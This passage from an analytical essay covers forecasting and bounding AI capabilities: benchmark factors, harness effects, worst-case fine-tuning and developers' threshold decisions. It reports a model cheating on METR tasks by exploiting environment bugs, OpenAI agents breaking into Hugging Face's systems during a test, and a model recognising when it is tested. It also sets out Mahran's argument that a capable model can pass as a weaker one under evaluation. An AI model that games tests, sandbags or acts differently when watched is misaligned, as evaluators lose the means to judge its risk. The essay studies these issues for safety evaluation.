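(1 + (K − 1)r)/K.

With 12 uncorrelated benchmarks, the first component explains about 8% of the variation in scores. With a correlation of 0.79 between each pair, it explains 81%. Zhu (2026) found a similar share in *One Capability or Many?*, which analysed 96 recent models and settings with scores on all 12 benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.79, and the first component explained 79% of the variation.

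Other collections give similar figures. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that the first component explained nearly 80% of the variation among 77 models on eight benchmarks, and the first three together about 97%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied a related method to 156 models on ten benchmarks and got 75%. For comparison, Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives a typical range of 40% to 60% for people.

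The share of variation that the largest factor explains depends on the tests, the method and the models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes an analysis of 29 models that produced three factors, the largest of which accounted for only 33% of the variation the tests had in common. The share also depends on how widely the models differ. A table that includes both old and new models will show a strong common factor simply because the new ones are better at nearly everything.

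Zhu tried to remove this effect by adjusting every benchmark for release date, which alone accounted for about half of the differences between models on the main factor. After the adjustment, the factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the sample was too small to establish the size of the fall. Some of the common factor therefore reflects general progress, which helps in forecasting the next generation of models but is less useful for telling apart two models released in the same month.

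### Forecasting one test from others

Ruan and colleagues used the components to predict results on harder tasks. If S is a model's list of component scores, they estimate its error rate E on a new task as

E = 1/(1 + exp(−(β·S + α))),

where β and α are numbers fitted to models that have already tried the task. This S-shaped curve keeps the estimate between 0 and 1. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they closely predicted how GPT-4 would do on two tests of AI agents. They also found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed such a curve and that results from small models were enough to predict them.

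GPT-4 was already available, so this tested the method on held-out results, which is easier than forecasting an unreleased model. The method also needs scores that vary between models. If every existing model scores zero on a task, many curves fit the results equally well, and they may give completely different predictions for the next model.

Forecasts based on loss have a worse record. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier project and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, performance was noisy, jumped, showed no trend, or got worse as the models improved at predicting text. On one test of common sense, the trend was smooth in one research group's experiments and went up and down in another's, though both used some of the same training data.

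Lourie and colleagues expect that better techniques may solve some of these problems. Training data seems to matter a great deal. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that loss corresponds well to ability across model sizes and network designs if the training data stays the same. Developers often change the data between generations, so this condition may not hold when they most need a forecast.

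Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and estimated models' scores on it from their scores on the other 11. For four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the differences between models. A set of three factors explained 81%, which suggests that a single average misses some useful information. But the estimates for each work benchmark still used scores from the other three, so predicting performance on a kind of task that none of the benchmarks covers would probably be harder.

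Epoch AI, a research organisation, gives each model a single score in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, using whatever results exist, so it can compare models that have taken different tests. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to them.

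Estimated ability has risen in roughly a straight line over time, even though the method doesn't use dates. A forecaster can therefore extend the line to get a reasonable estimate of the next model's overall ability. But two models with the same estimated ability get the same prediction for every benchmark, even if one is much better at biology.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) defines 18 scales for what a question demands, rates each question on all of them, and estimates the level a model can reach on each scale. It then uses these levels to predict success on new questions, including ones from unfamiliar benchmarks. In principle, experts could rate the demands of a dangerous task, and so predict whether a model would succeed, without asking the model to do it. The prediction would still be wrong if the task depended on something the 18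 scales left out.

### Uneven abilities

A strong common factor doesn't mean that a model is equally good at everything. Suppose three models score 90%, 94% and 98% on a law exam and 5%, 10% and 15% on a test of spatial reasoning. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, so one component explains all of the variation, yet every model is excellent at law and poor at spatial reasoning. The analysis doesn't show this gap because it first subtracts the average score on each test.

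This reconciles the statistics with much of *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, in which the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue that AI systems needn't follow human patterns of ability. An IQ test may indicate a person's other abilities, they write, but that correlation is within one species. They also argue that any overall score depends on how its designer weights different goals and environments, and that other weights could be equally reasonable. This is a good objection to calling a model "as intelligent as a person", but a weaker objection to forecasting a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others, which requires only a pattern that holds among models.

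That pattern may be changing. Krakauer divided models by release date and analysed their scores on four benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from the year to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began training models to reason at length. Four models are far too few to establish a trend, as Krakauer acknowledges. Scores from four models can have at most three components, so the first would explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random. Zhu's figure of 79%, from a much larger sample in July 2026, is some evidence that the common factor persists.

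Developers can also break the pattern on purpose. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored about as well as ordinary ones on general tests, but did no better than guessing on the harder version of the weapons-related biology test. A forecast of their biology score from their general scores would have been too high. By the same reasoning, a forecast of hacking ability would be too low for a model trained intensively on hacking, which is the more dangerous error for anyone who wants an upper bound.

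### What an average can say about one dangerous task

In Zhu's test, predictions from the average of the other benchmarks had a typical error of 0.47 standard deviations. If models' success rates on a set of practice break-ins had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the typical error would be about 9 points. Suppose a forecast gives the next model a 20% success rate. If the errors follow a bell curve, the true rate has a 95% chance of lying between roughly 1% and 39%. That is precise enough to help a company decide which tests to run first, but not to show that the model will stay below a danger level of 25%.

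A forecast can still strengthen the case for a bound when used alongside tests. Modest scores on general benchmarks, like a record of what the training text left out, can lower the estimated probability that a model has a dangerous ability before anyone tests for it directly. How much this helps depends on how reliable such forecasts have been for dangerous tasks, which general benchmarks can't show.

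Researchers could get better evidence by publishing forecasts before a developer trains each new model. They could choose safe tasks that stand in for specific harms, score each step as well as complete success, and state an upper limit for each result. Others could then count how often the models exceeded those limits. If no model exceeded its limit in 60 independent forecasts, the failure rate would be below 5% with 95% confidence by the rule of three, at least for similar tasks and models.

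To isolate the effect of breadth, researchers could train some models on many subjects and others on one, then forecast the same abilities in both groups. If the forecast errors were larger for the broad models, generality would be making particular abilities harder to predict. If the errors were the same or smaller, a broad model would still produce more surprises in total, but its breadth would be no reason to distrust a forecast about a specific danger.

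## How much more a model can do than its tests show

Forecasters check their predictions against test scores, but a test score records only what one team got out of a model with one set-up. The elicitation gap is the difference between that result and the best result anyone could get. If the tests produced a score of a, and the best possible score for the same model is a*, the gap is a* − a. Anyone who can show that the gap is at most G has an upper bound, because then

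a* ≤ a + G.

Testers know a. The dispute is about whether anyone can justify a value of G small enough to be useful.

### No sign that testing is finished

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that tests provide lower bounds on a model's capability but not upper ones. They reason that another set-up might turn any failure into a success, and that no principled method shows when testers have reached the best possible result. They conclude that more thorough testing of the same kind won't provide an upper bound.

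Their main example concerns a scaffold, software that gives a model tools, memory or repeated attempts. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, a now-obsolete OpenAI model, succeeded on only 5% of one group of tasks in a security benchmark. Later that year, a Google project gave the model a new scaffold, and it succeeded on 71% of the tasks at the first attempt and on all of them with repeated attempts.

This would have defeated the hypothetical inability argument about the payroll server, which allowed for a twentyfold improvement on the measured success rate. GPT-4 Turbo's score also rose twentyfold, and it stopped there only because it had reached 100%.

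Testing the parts of a dangerous task separately has a similar weakness. A model that narrowly fails at each part may look safe, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that it might learn what it lacks from material in its prompt.

Their conclusion is a little stronger than their argument supports. To justify a value of G, testers need to show only that any remaining improvement is smaller than G, not that they found the best possible set-up. We can't prove that any sprinter has run 100 metres as fast as a human being could, but we can be sure that no one will run it in five seconds, because we have a century of results and the record falls by hundredths of a second. The GPT-4 Turbo example is therefore more damaging than the general point about optimal testing, because it shows that scores for an unchanged model can differ by a very large amount.

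### One model with two harnesses

Better models haven't made the set-up unimportant. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games that come without instructions. The score measures how efficiently a model plays compared with people, so it isn't simply the share of games the model finishes. The foundation used two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for each level of reasoning effort:

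| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model has to decide which notes to carry forward as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which shortens a long conversation by summarising it. ARC Prize regards the first as a comparison of models under equal conditions and the second as a measure of how well a model does with the features its own developer designed for it.

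The first column is therefore the one to use for ranking models, but an upper bound requires the second. A tester with only the Standard harness would have needed a G of about 37 points to cover the best score in the table, even at the best level of effort, and 82 points at low effort.

OpenAI had reported the same effect two months earlier for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the history got too long. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, without retraining. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later found a large difference for Astra in its own tests. OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and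 its coding tool, Codex, so ordinary customers had a better set-up than the testers.

Comparing scores across the two harnesses exaggerates progress. Many reports, including one from the news site TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored with the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects this and gives 62.7% as the right figure to compare with 7.8%. The rise from 7.8% to 62.7% is still eightfold and reflects a change of model, while the rise from 62.7% to 99.9% mainly reflects a change of harness.

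The harness also affects scores outside puzzle games. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison on 89 computer tasks in which a single model's pass rate ranged from 20% to 80% across harnesses.

Some evidence suggests that the gap may shrink. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) argues that, with a stronger model, a basic harness tends to catch up with the specialised harness that a weaker model needed, because developers now train models to work as coding agents. The preprint describes the evidence for the role of training as suggestive. The ARC results only partly fit this idea, because OpenAI's models, which are trained to work with their earlier reasoning in view, did badly when a harness removed it. Such training can make specialised harnesses less necessary while making a model's score more sensitive to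 whether the tester reproduces its training conditions.

### Three results from the same test runs

Scores can also vary widely when testers change only the scoring method. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates each model's 50% time horizon. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. METR (2026) obtained three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol that differ by a factor of more than 20.

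The model often cheated. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task didn't allow, and METR detected this more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same scaffold. The estimate depends on what the scorer does with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
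| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The first row follows METR's usual method, which assumes that a model that cheated couldn't have done the task honestly. Nobody knows whether that's true, since the model may have been able to finish the task without cheating. The last row counts finding the shortcut as doing the work. Leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated avoids both assumptions, but METR then had no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

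This spread is uncertainty about a, the measured score, before anyone adds a margin for what the testers missed. It differs from the elicitation gap on ARC-AGI-3 because nobody drew anything more out of the model. The right way to count cheating also depends on the harm. Cheating is weak evidence about whether a model can build a large program that works, but stronger evidence about whether it could get into the payroll server, since finding an unintended way past a restriction is part of that task. A scorer who marks every such attempt as a failure may therefore understate the model's ability to get into the server.

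METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It nevertheless concluded that the model's skills in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art, and that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. METR based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgement is reasonable, but this kind of forecast works for general ability and is less reliable for one particular skill. METR notes that OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but that METR didn't change its conclusions as a result.

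### What an evaluator can tell apart

A model may also underperform when people test it, and its score then understates what it can do. The preprint *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a mathematical argument that no amount of testing from the outside can rule this out. The argument starts from the premise that evaluators, whether people or programs, can judge only by the differences they notice.

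Two worked solutions to the same problem can both end with the answer 8 even though only one of them contains a mistake in its reasoning. An evaluator who reads only the final answers can't tell the solutions apart, so no question the evaluator can mark will separate a model that notices the mistake from one that doesn't.

A different evaluator could read the reasoning and ask both models whether each solution is valid. The model that can't detect the mistake would have to give the same answer both times, so it would get one wrong. The other model could get both right, which would show that it can tell the solutions apart. But if it answered "valid" both times, its answers would be identical to the weaker model's, so a failure doesn't show that a model can't detect the mistake.

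For the general statement, write s ≡ₘ t if the model can't tell input s from input t, and s ≡ₑ t if the evaluator can't. Mahran proves a bound that works in only one direction:

- If s ≡ₘ t implies s ≡ₑ t for every pair of inputs, the model notices everything the evaluator does. It can then pass any test the evaluator is able to grade, and it can also behave exactly like a model that notices less.
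- If there is a pair that the evaluator can tell apart and the model can't, and no single answer is acceptable for both, the model fails on at least one of them once the evaluator has tried both.

Passing a suitable test sets a minimum on what a model can distinguish, but no result sets a maximum unless the evaluator assumes that the model is trying. A model could pass by guessing at random, but repeating the test makes this very unlikely. If the model calls each solution valid with probability p, it judges one valid and one invalid solution correctly with probability p(1 − p), which is at most a quarter. If the evaluator presents each solution ten times, the chance of getting all 20 right is at most 4⁻¹⁰, or about one in a million.

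The results depend on several assumptions:

- The model's answer depends only on what it perceives in the current input, so it carries no memory from one question to the next. A random choice counts as part of the input.
- Two inputs are either distinguishable or not, with nothing in between.
- The evaluator tries every relevant input, which nobody can do with 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts.
- At least one acceptable answer exists for every input. In the main test, the answers are also things the evaluator could receive as inputs, and they arrive unchanged.
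- A model that passes for a weaker one knows how the weaker one would answer, and is able to work out those answers.

A system can also tell inputs apart without being able to do much with them. A program that only copies its prompt distinguishes every input but has no skills. Language models can copy their prompts too, and Mahran accepts that a system that can do this never falls below its evaluator, unless something else makes it confuse inputs. The minimum is therefore almost worthless for these models. The useful part of the theory is that a capable model can produce the same outputs as a less capable one.

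That part is correct, but it rules out only a proof of what a model can't do, so an estimate is still possible. An examiner can't prove from a candidate's silence that the candidate speaks no French, but can still be fairly sure of it if candidates have no reason to hide their French and rarely do. The theorem likewise shows that a model could pass for a weaker one, but not how likely this is. Mahran rightly concludes only that a safety case that relies solely on a model's behaviour in tests has to assume the model's cooperation, and should state that assumption.

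The theory can help in choosing evaluators. If one grader reads only final answers, another who does the same adds nothing, however careful, but one who reads the reasoning can catch differences that the first missed. Mahran also limits the impossibility result to a model that stays the same during testing, so it doesn't cover evaluators who can retrain the model.

### Training a model to do its worst

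Before releasing a model, a developer can retrain it to test how dangerous an attacker could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI before the company released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, as they describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, a good training system and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they rewarded the model for complying with requests it would normally refuse, and trained it further on material from biology and cybersecurity.

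OpenAI compared the retrained model with its o3 model, which it had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. A model at the High level in biology could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On four outside tests it did about as well as o3 on average. In cybersecurity it scored below o3 throughout, and the special training produced no clear improvement on the hardest competition problems. None of the models succeeded in any of the practice networks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the retrained model did not reach the High level in either field.

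This is better evidence than an ordinary test, which leaves open whether somebody could get more out of the model by trying harder. Here, people with some of the best training methods in the industry tried hard and improved its cybersecurity performance only slightly. They also tried other methods, including training on successful examples and having the model choose among several possible next steps, and gained no more than four percentage points. They estimated from repeated attempts that the model would need 367 tries per problem to solve 75% of the hardest set. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but would probably attract attention on somebody else's live system.

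Wallace and colleagues still list ways they may have fallen short of the maximum. Their training sets were fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and their scaffolds were simple. They didn't restore the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training text, though doing so might have helped with tasks that depend on knowledge. Most of the failures in cybersecurity came from general weaknesses, such as mismanaging time, misusing tools or stopping too early. Better scaffolds often fix such problems, as GPT-4 Turbo's improvement suggests, so the cybersecurity part of the estimate may become outdated. The comparison with o3 also relies on the earlier judgement that o3 was below the High level, which was itself based on tests and could be wrong.

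Barnett and Thiergart point out that, however large the budget, people can train a model to show an ability only if they have examples of it or can at least recognise success. They can do that for known types of security flaw, but not for a type that nobody has discovered.

It is also unclear whether a higher score after such training reflects skills the model already had or new ones. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) reserves the word "elicitation" for training that makes the model more reliable at behaviour it could already reach, and calls training that extends what the model can reach "creation". The distinction hardly matters for a model with public weights, because attackers can do both, so a bound has to cover both. For a model that outsiders can't retrain, the worst-case score may include skills that the original never had,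 in which case the estimate errs on the safe side.

### A margin based on past improvements

Another reply is to measure how much older models improved after their release and to allow for as much again. Percentages are a poor unit for this, since 5 points on one test may mean more than 20 on another, and no score can pass 100%. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore convert each improvement into training computation. If a model trained with computation C reaches some score with the help of a new technique, and a model without the technique would need computation C′ to reach the same score, the compute-equivalent gain is

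C′/C.

Researchers taught a fairly small model called Toolformer to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. On those tests, learning to use tools therefore helped the model more than increasing its training computation about 20-fold would have.

Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning a model for them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers leave a "safety buffer" by taking protective measures before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. If developers expect danger from models trained with 10²⁶ operations, and later techniques might give a gain of 20, they would take those measures at 5 × 10²⁴ operations.

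The factor is hard to choose. Many of the published gains are only minimums, because the enhanced model beat the largest model available for comparison. The gains also vary widely from task to task. Training a model on people's preferences gave a factor of more than 3,900 for following instructions and no gain on many other language tests. Combining techniques adds more uncertainty. Two techniques that each give a factor of 20 might give 400 together, or barely more than 20 if they fix the same mistakes. If the combined factor is 400, the developer should act at 2.5 × 10²³ operations. Davidson and colleagues say that nobody knows how large the combined effect could be.

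Small shortfalls in a test's set-up can compound into a large one. *Frontier Lag* illustrates this with nine features of a set-up, such as tools and reasoning effort. If each feature brings out 95% of what the model could do, and their effects multiply, the test brings out 63%. At 90% each, it brings out only 39%. These figures are illustrations, not measurements, and in practice a strength in one feature can make up for a weakness in another.

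Newer results suggest that the margin has to cover techniques that depend on models nobody has built yet. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), researchers had language models write scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. In the comparison with the largest difference, scaffolds that GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself raised its accuracy by 17 percentage points, and scaffolds by stronger models raised it by 31. So a model can become more capable after its release because people use newer, better models to improve it. However, the best scaffolds worked partly by exploiting regularities in the benchmark that real tasks may not have.

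Evaluators already make informal allowances for later progress. When METR tested GPT-5, it judged that further incremental development of similar models was also unlikely to pose certain serious risks. It later tested one such model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend, and considered it a low-risk improvement. By METR's own assessment, then, its earlier judgment was right in this case, but one success over a short period is weak evidence that such judgments are reliable.

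Retesting old models would give a better record. A laboratory could keep a model unchanged, have new teams try to raise its scores every six months with the latest tools, and publish how much the scores rose. After doing this for many models and tasks, it could report how often the improvement exceeded a given margin within two years. That would justify a value of G as an estimate valid for a limited time, but the estimate would not cover techniques unlike any in the record.

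### Outdoing the attackers

Barnett and Thiergart concede a point that matters for most misuse. To judge whether people could misuse an existing model, evaluators only need to be better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses, even if they don't find everything the model can do. If experts with every advantage can't get the model to help with a break-in, a novice probably can't either. Here a* means the best result any likely attacker could get, a lower and more manageable target than the best result possible.

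A developer can give evaluators a version of the model that doesn't refuse, let them retrain it, and pay specialists to help. Outsiders who can only send prompts to the finished product have none of these advantages. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations meet the condition. They think it very likely that these evaluations overlook important methods of attack or fail to bring out what the model can do, but they accept that evaluators could meet the condition in principle.

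The advantage disappears if attackers get the weights, whether the developer publishes them or somebody steals them. It is also weak against governments, which may have more money and specialists than the evaluators, and secret knowledge that the evaluators can't take into account. Attackers outnumber evaluators too. Only one attacker has to find a method the evaluators missed, and that person can tell the others.

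Evaluators also usually finish testing before release, while attackers can use every scaffold that appears afterwards. A company that keeps the weights private can repeat its tests with the new tools and restrict the model if it turns out to be more dangerous. Once a company publishes the weights, it can't withdraw them, so its original safety margin has to be enough for as long as anyone uses the model.

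Barnett and Thiergart add that skilled attackers may not bother with a model less capable than they are, since they could do the work themselves. This makes the concession more useful for weaker models, although even those might make an attack worthwhile by automating it on a large scale. The concession doesn't apply to the risk that an AI system acts harmfully on its own, because there is no human attacker for the evaluators to outdo, and the system might use abilities that no person had brought out.

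## How developers and regulators decide without a proven bound

A company that has just trained a model has to choose safeguards before anyone knows the limits of what the model can do. People who disagree about whether language models can be bounded also disagree about how much evidence a release needs and who should have to supply it. For the most serious harms, several AI companies have adopted the same basic rule, which is to act as if a model has a dangerous capability when tests can't rule it out.

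### Acting as if the capability were present

Suppose a model would be dangerous if it could complete a share T of some practice tasks. As before, a is the share it completed in tests, and G is an allowance for what the testers missed. A company could wait to add safeguards until a ≥ T, when it has seen the danger for itself. Under the precautionary rule, it adds them unless

a + G < T.

Suppose the danger level is 20%, the model scored 8% and the allowance is 15 points. The true figure could be as high as 23%, so the company adds the safeguards even though no test has shown that the model is dangerous.

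Under the rule, anyone who wants to skip the safeguards has to show that the capability is absent. Developers and regulators can therefore decide what to do even though the rule doesn't produce an upper bound.

A simple calculation supports this. Let p be the probability that the model has the capability, H the harm that safeguards would prevent if it does, and C the cost of the safeguards. They are worth having if pH > C, or

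p > C/H.

If the harm would be 1,000 times as costly as the safeguards, a probability of just over 0.1% is enough to justify them.

Read literally, though, the rule would apply to almost every capable model and every harm, because tests never rule anything out completely. A company has to decide how much doubt is enough for the rule to apply, and most disputes about the rule are over that decision.

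### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than it had used before. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Anthropic's policy requires stricter safeguards if a model has reached a capability threshold or if the company hasn't determined that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic had determined this for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. It later wrote that with Opus 4 it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training who tried to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

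Anthropic added classifiers, programs that scan prompts and answers for a narrow range of weapons-related information. It also used more than 100 security controls to protect the weights from theft. One control caps how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. If the weights filled a terabyte and the cap were one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy them, giving security staff time to notice.

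A false alarm in this case would mean that a harmless model had unnecessary safeguards and some biologists couldn't get answers to legitimate questions. Anthropic could correct that mistake, and said it might remove or adjust the protections if it found that the model was below the threshold. A miss would be much harder to correct, since nobody can take back instructions that a weapon-maker has already read.

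Anthropic also said it had ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but that its May 2025 policy contained no public definition. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. The objection is still fair, because outsiders can't check whether a model needs a standard they haven't seen.

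### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, rates dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for Astra, which was still in development. A model is Critical if it can do either of these things:

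- Without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, and write working programs to exploit them.
- Plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests. It took these steps before release because a model with such skills can do damage while its developer is still testing it. During a cybersecurity test that summer, other OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites that incident and early evidence about Astra as reasons for stronger safeguards throughout training.

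OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated the model Astra as Critical on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. Those flaws might have appeared in its training text, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During the test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate trials led by experts, it built an attack that escaped a hardened browser's isolation and ran commands on the computer.

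One success is enough to establish a capability, so OpenAI needed only 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to a firm finding. If it had waited for proof of danger before tightening controls, it would have spent those 25 days working on a Critical model under weaker ones.

Despite the designation, OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with stronger protections and limited its advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI now needed evidence about its safeguards, which are also hard to bound. In its jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of at least one success. That is why OpenAI doesn't rely on refusals alone. The attacker would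 also have to evade classifiers and account monitoring, and might get a useless answer, so the chance of a successful attack would be lower than 83%.

OpenAI warned that its extra layers of checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate users' work, including defensive security work and tasks with no obvious connection to security.

### What supports a finding of "not reached"

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and reported that the model had reached its CB-1 threshold for chemical and biological weapons but not the higher one, CB-2. A CB-1 model can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon that could kill on a catastrophic scale. A CB-2 model can replace the world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

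Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 bases the CB-2 finding largely on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and hadn't improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. Much of the case therefore depends on the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1.

For those earlier tests, experts used a version of Mythos 5.1 without refusal training to plan catastrophic attacks. They rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable expert, a third gave it 0, and nobody gave it 4. The model made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, presented guessed yields and doses as facts, and rarely had new ideas. Users who knew enough to challenge its advice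 tended to catch the mistakes, while others left them in their plans.

This last finding is the best evidence that the model was below CB-2, because a team that needs an expert to catch the model's mistakes hasn't replaced the expert. A better scaffold, perhaps with a second model checking every calculation, might still remove some of those mistakes.

Another exercise, by contrast, suggests that the model can already replace some specialist knowledge. Five biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease, working in teams with specialists in using language models. Two teams included experts in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The expert teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. The exercise tested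 only plans on paper, which are far from a working weapon.

An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model probably hadn't reached CB-2 but considers the evidence weak. It estimates that Anthropic may have used fewer than ten experts, including three on chemical weapons. If one qualified chemist in four would have given the model a 4, a panel of three would have a 42% chance of including none of them, compared with about 0.02% for a panel of 30. The review also argues that an automated test of RNA sequence design may have understated the model's ability. People had two to three hours for the task, while the model had a budget of a million tokens, worth about $50. The reviewers estimate that people had two to ten times the model's resources.

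The finding also depends on how Anthropic defines the threshold. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card called the CB-2 decision for Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The company thought that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but didn't count this as CB-2 because helping experts is not the same as replacing them. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an earlier version of the policy described the threshold as assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic calls the new wording a clarification, but it seems more demanding, and Mythos 5 might have met the threshold under the old wording.

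Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 had not reached the CB-2 threshold, but still gave it the same expanded biological safeguards as its recent Fable models. These safeguards restrict some dual-use research. A wrong judgment about CB-2 would therefore do less damage than if that judgment alone decided which safeguards to use.

### Later models and thresholds without numbers

Anthropic again decided that its next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached CB-2. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but wants to know what result would have changed it. In one exercise, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the plans without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. If each model is only slightly better than the last, and developers judge it mainly by comparing it with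 its predecessor, they could pass a dangerous level without noticing. Setting a numerical threshold in advance would make this less likely.

Even a numerical threshold leaves room for dispute. One of Anthropic's tests for risk from automated research is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's AI development. Mowshowitz reports that METR put the acceleration inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. He disputes Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold. METR's estimate was for a different internal model, though Mowshowitz considers the two fairly close. If the estimate also applies to Mythos 5.2, a strict reading of "cannot rule out" would count the threshold as reached, because the range includes 2.

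According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, in November 2026 OpenAI rated its newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, Critical in cybersecurity and, for the first time in a public release, High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI also found that the model showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, which makes any "not reached" finding about it weaker evidence.

### Who supplies the assurance

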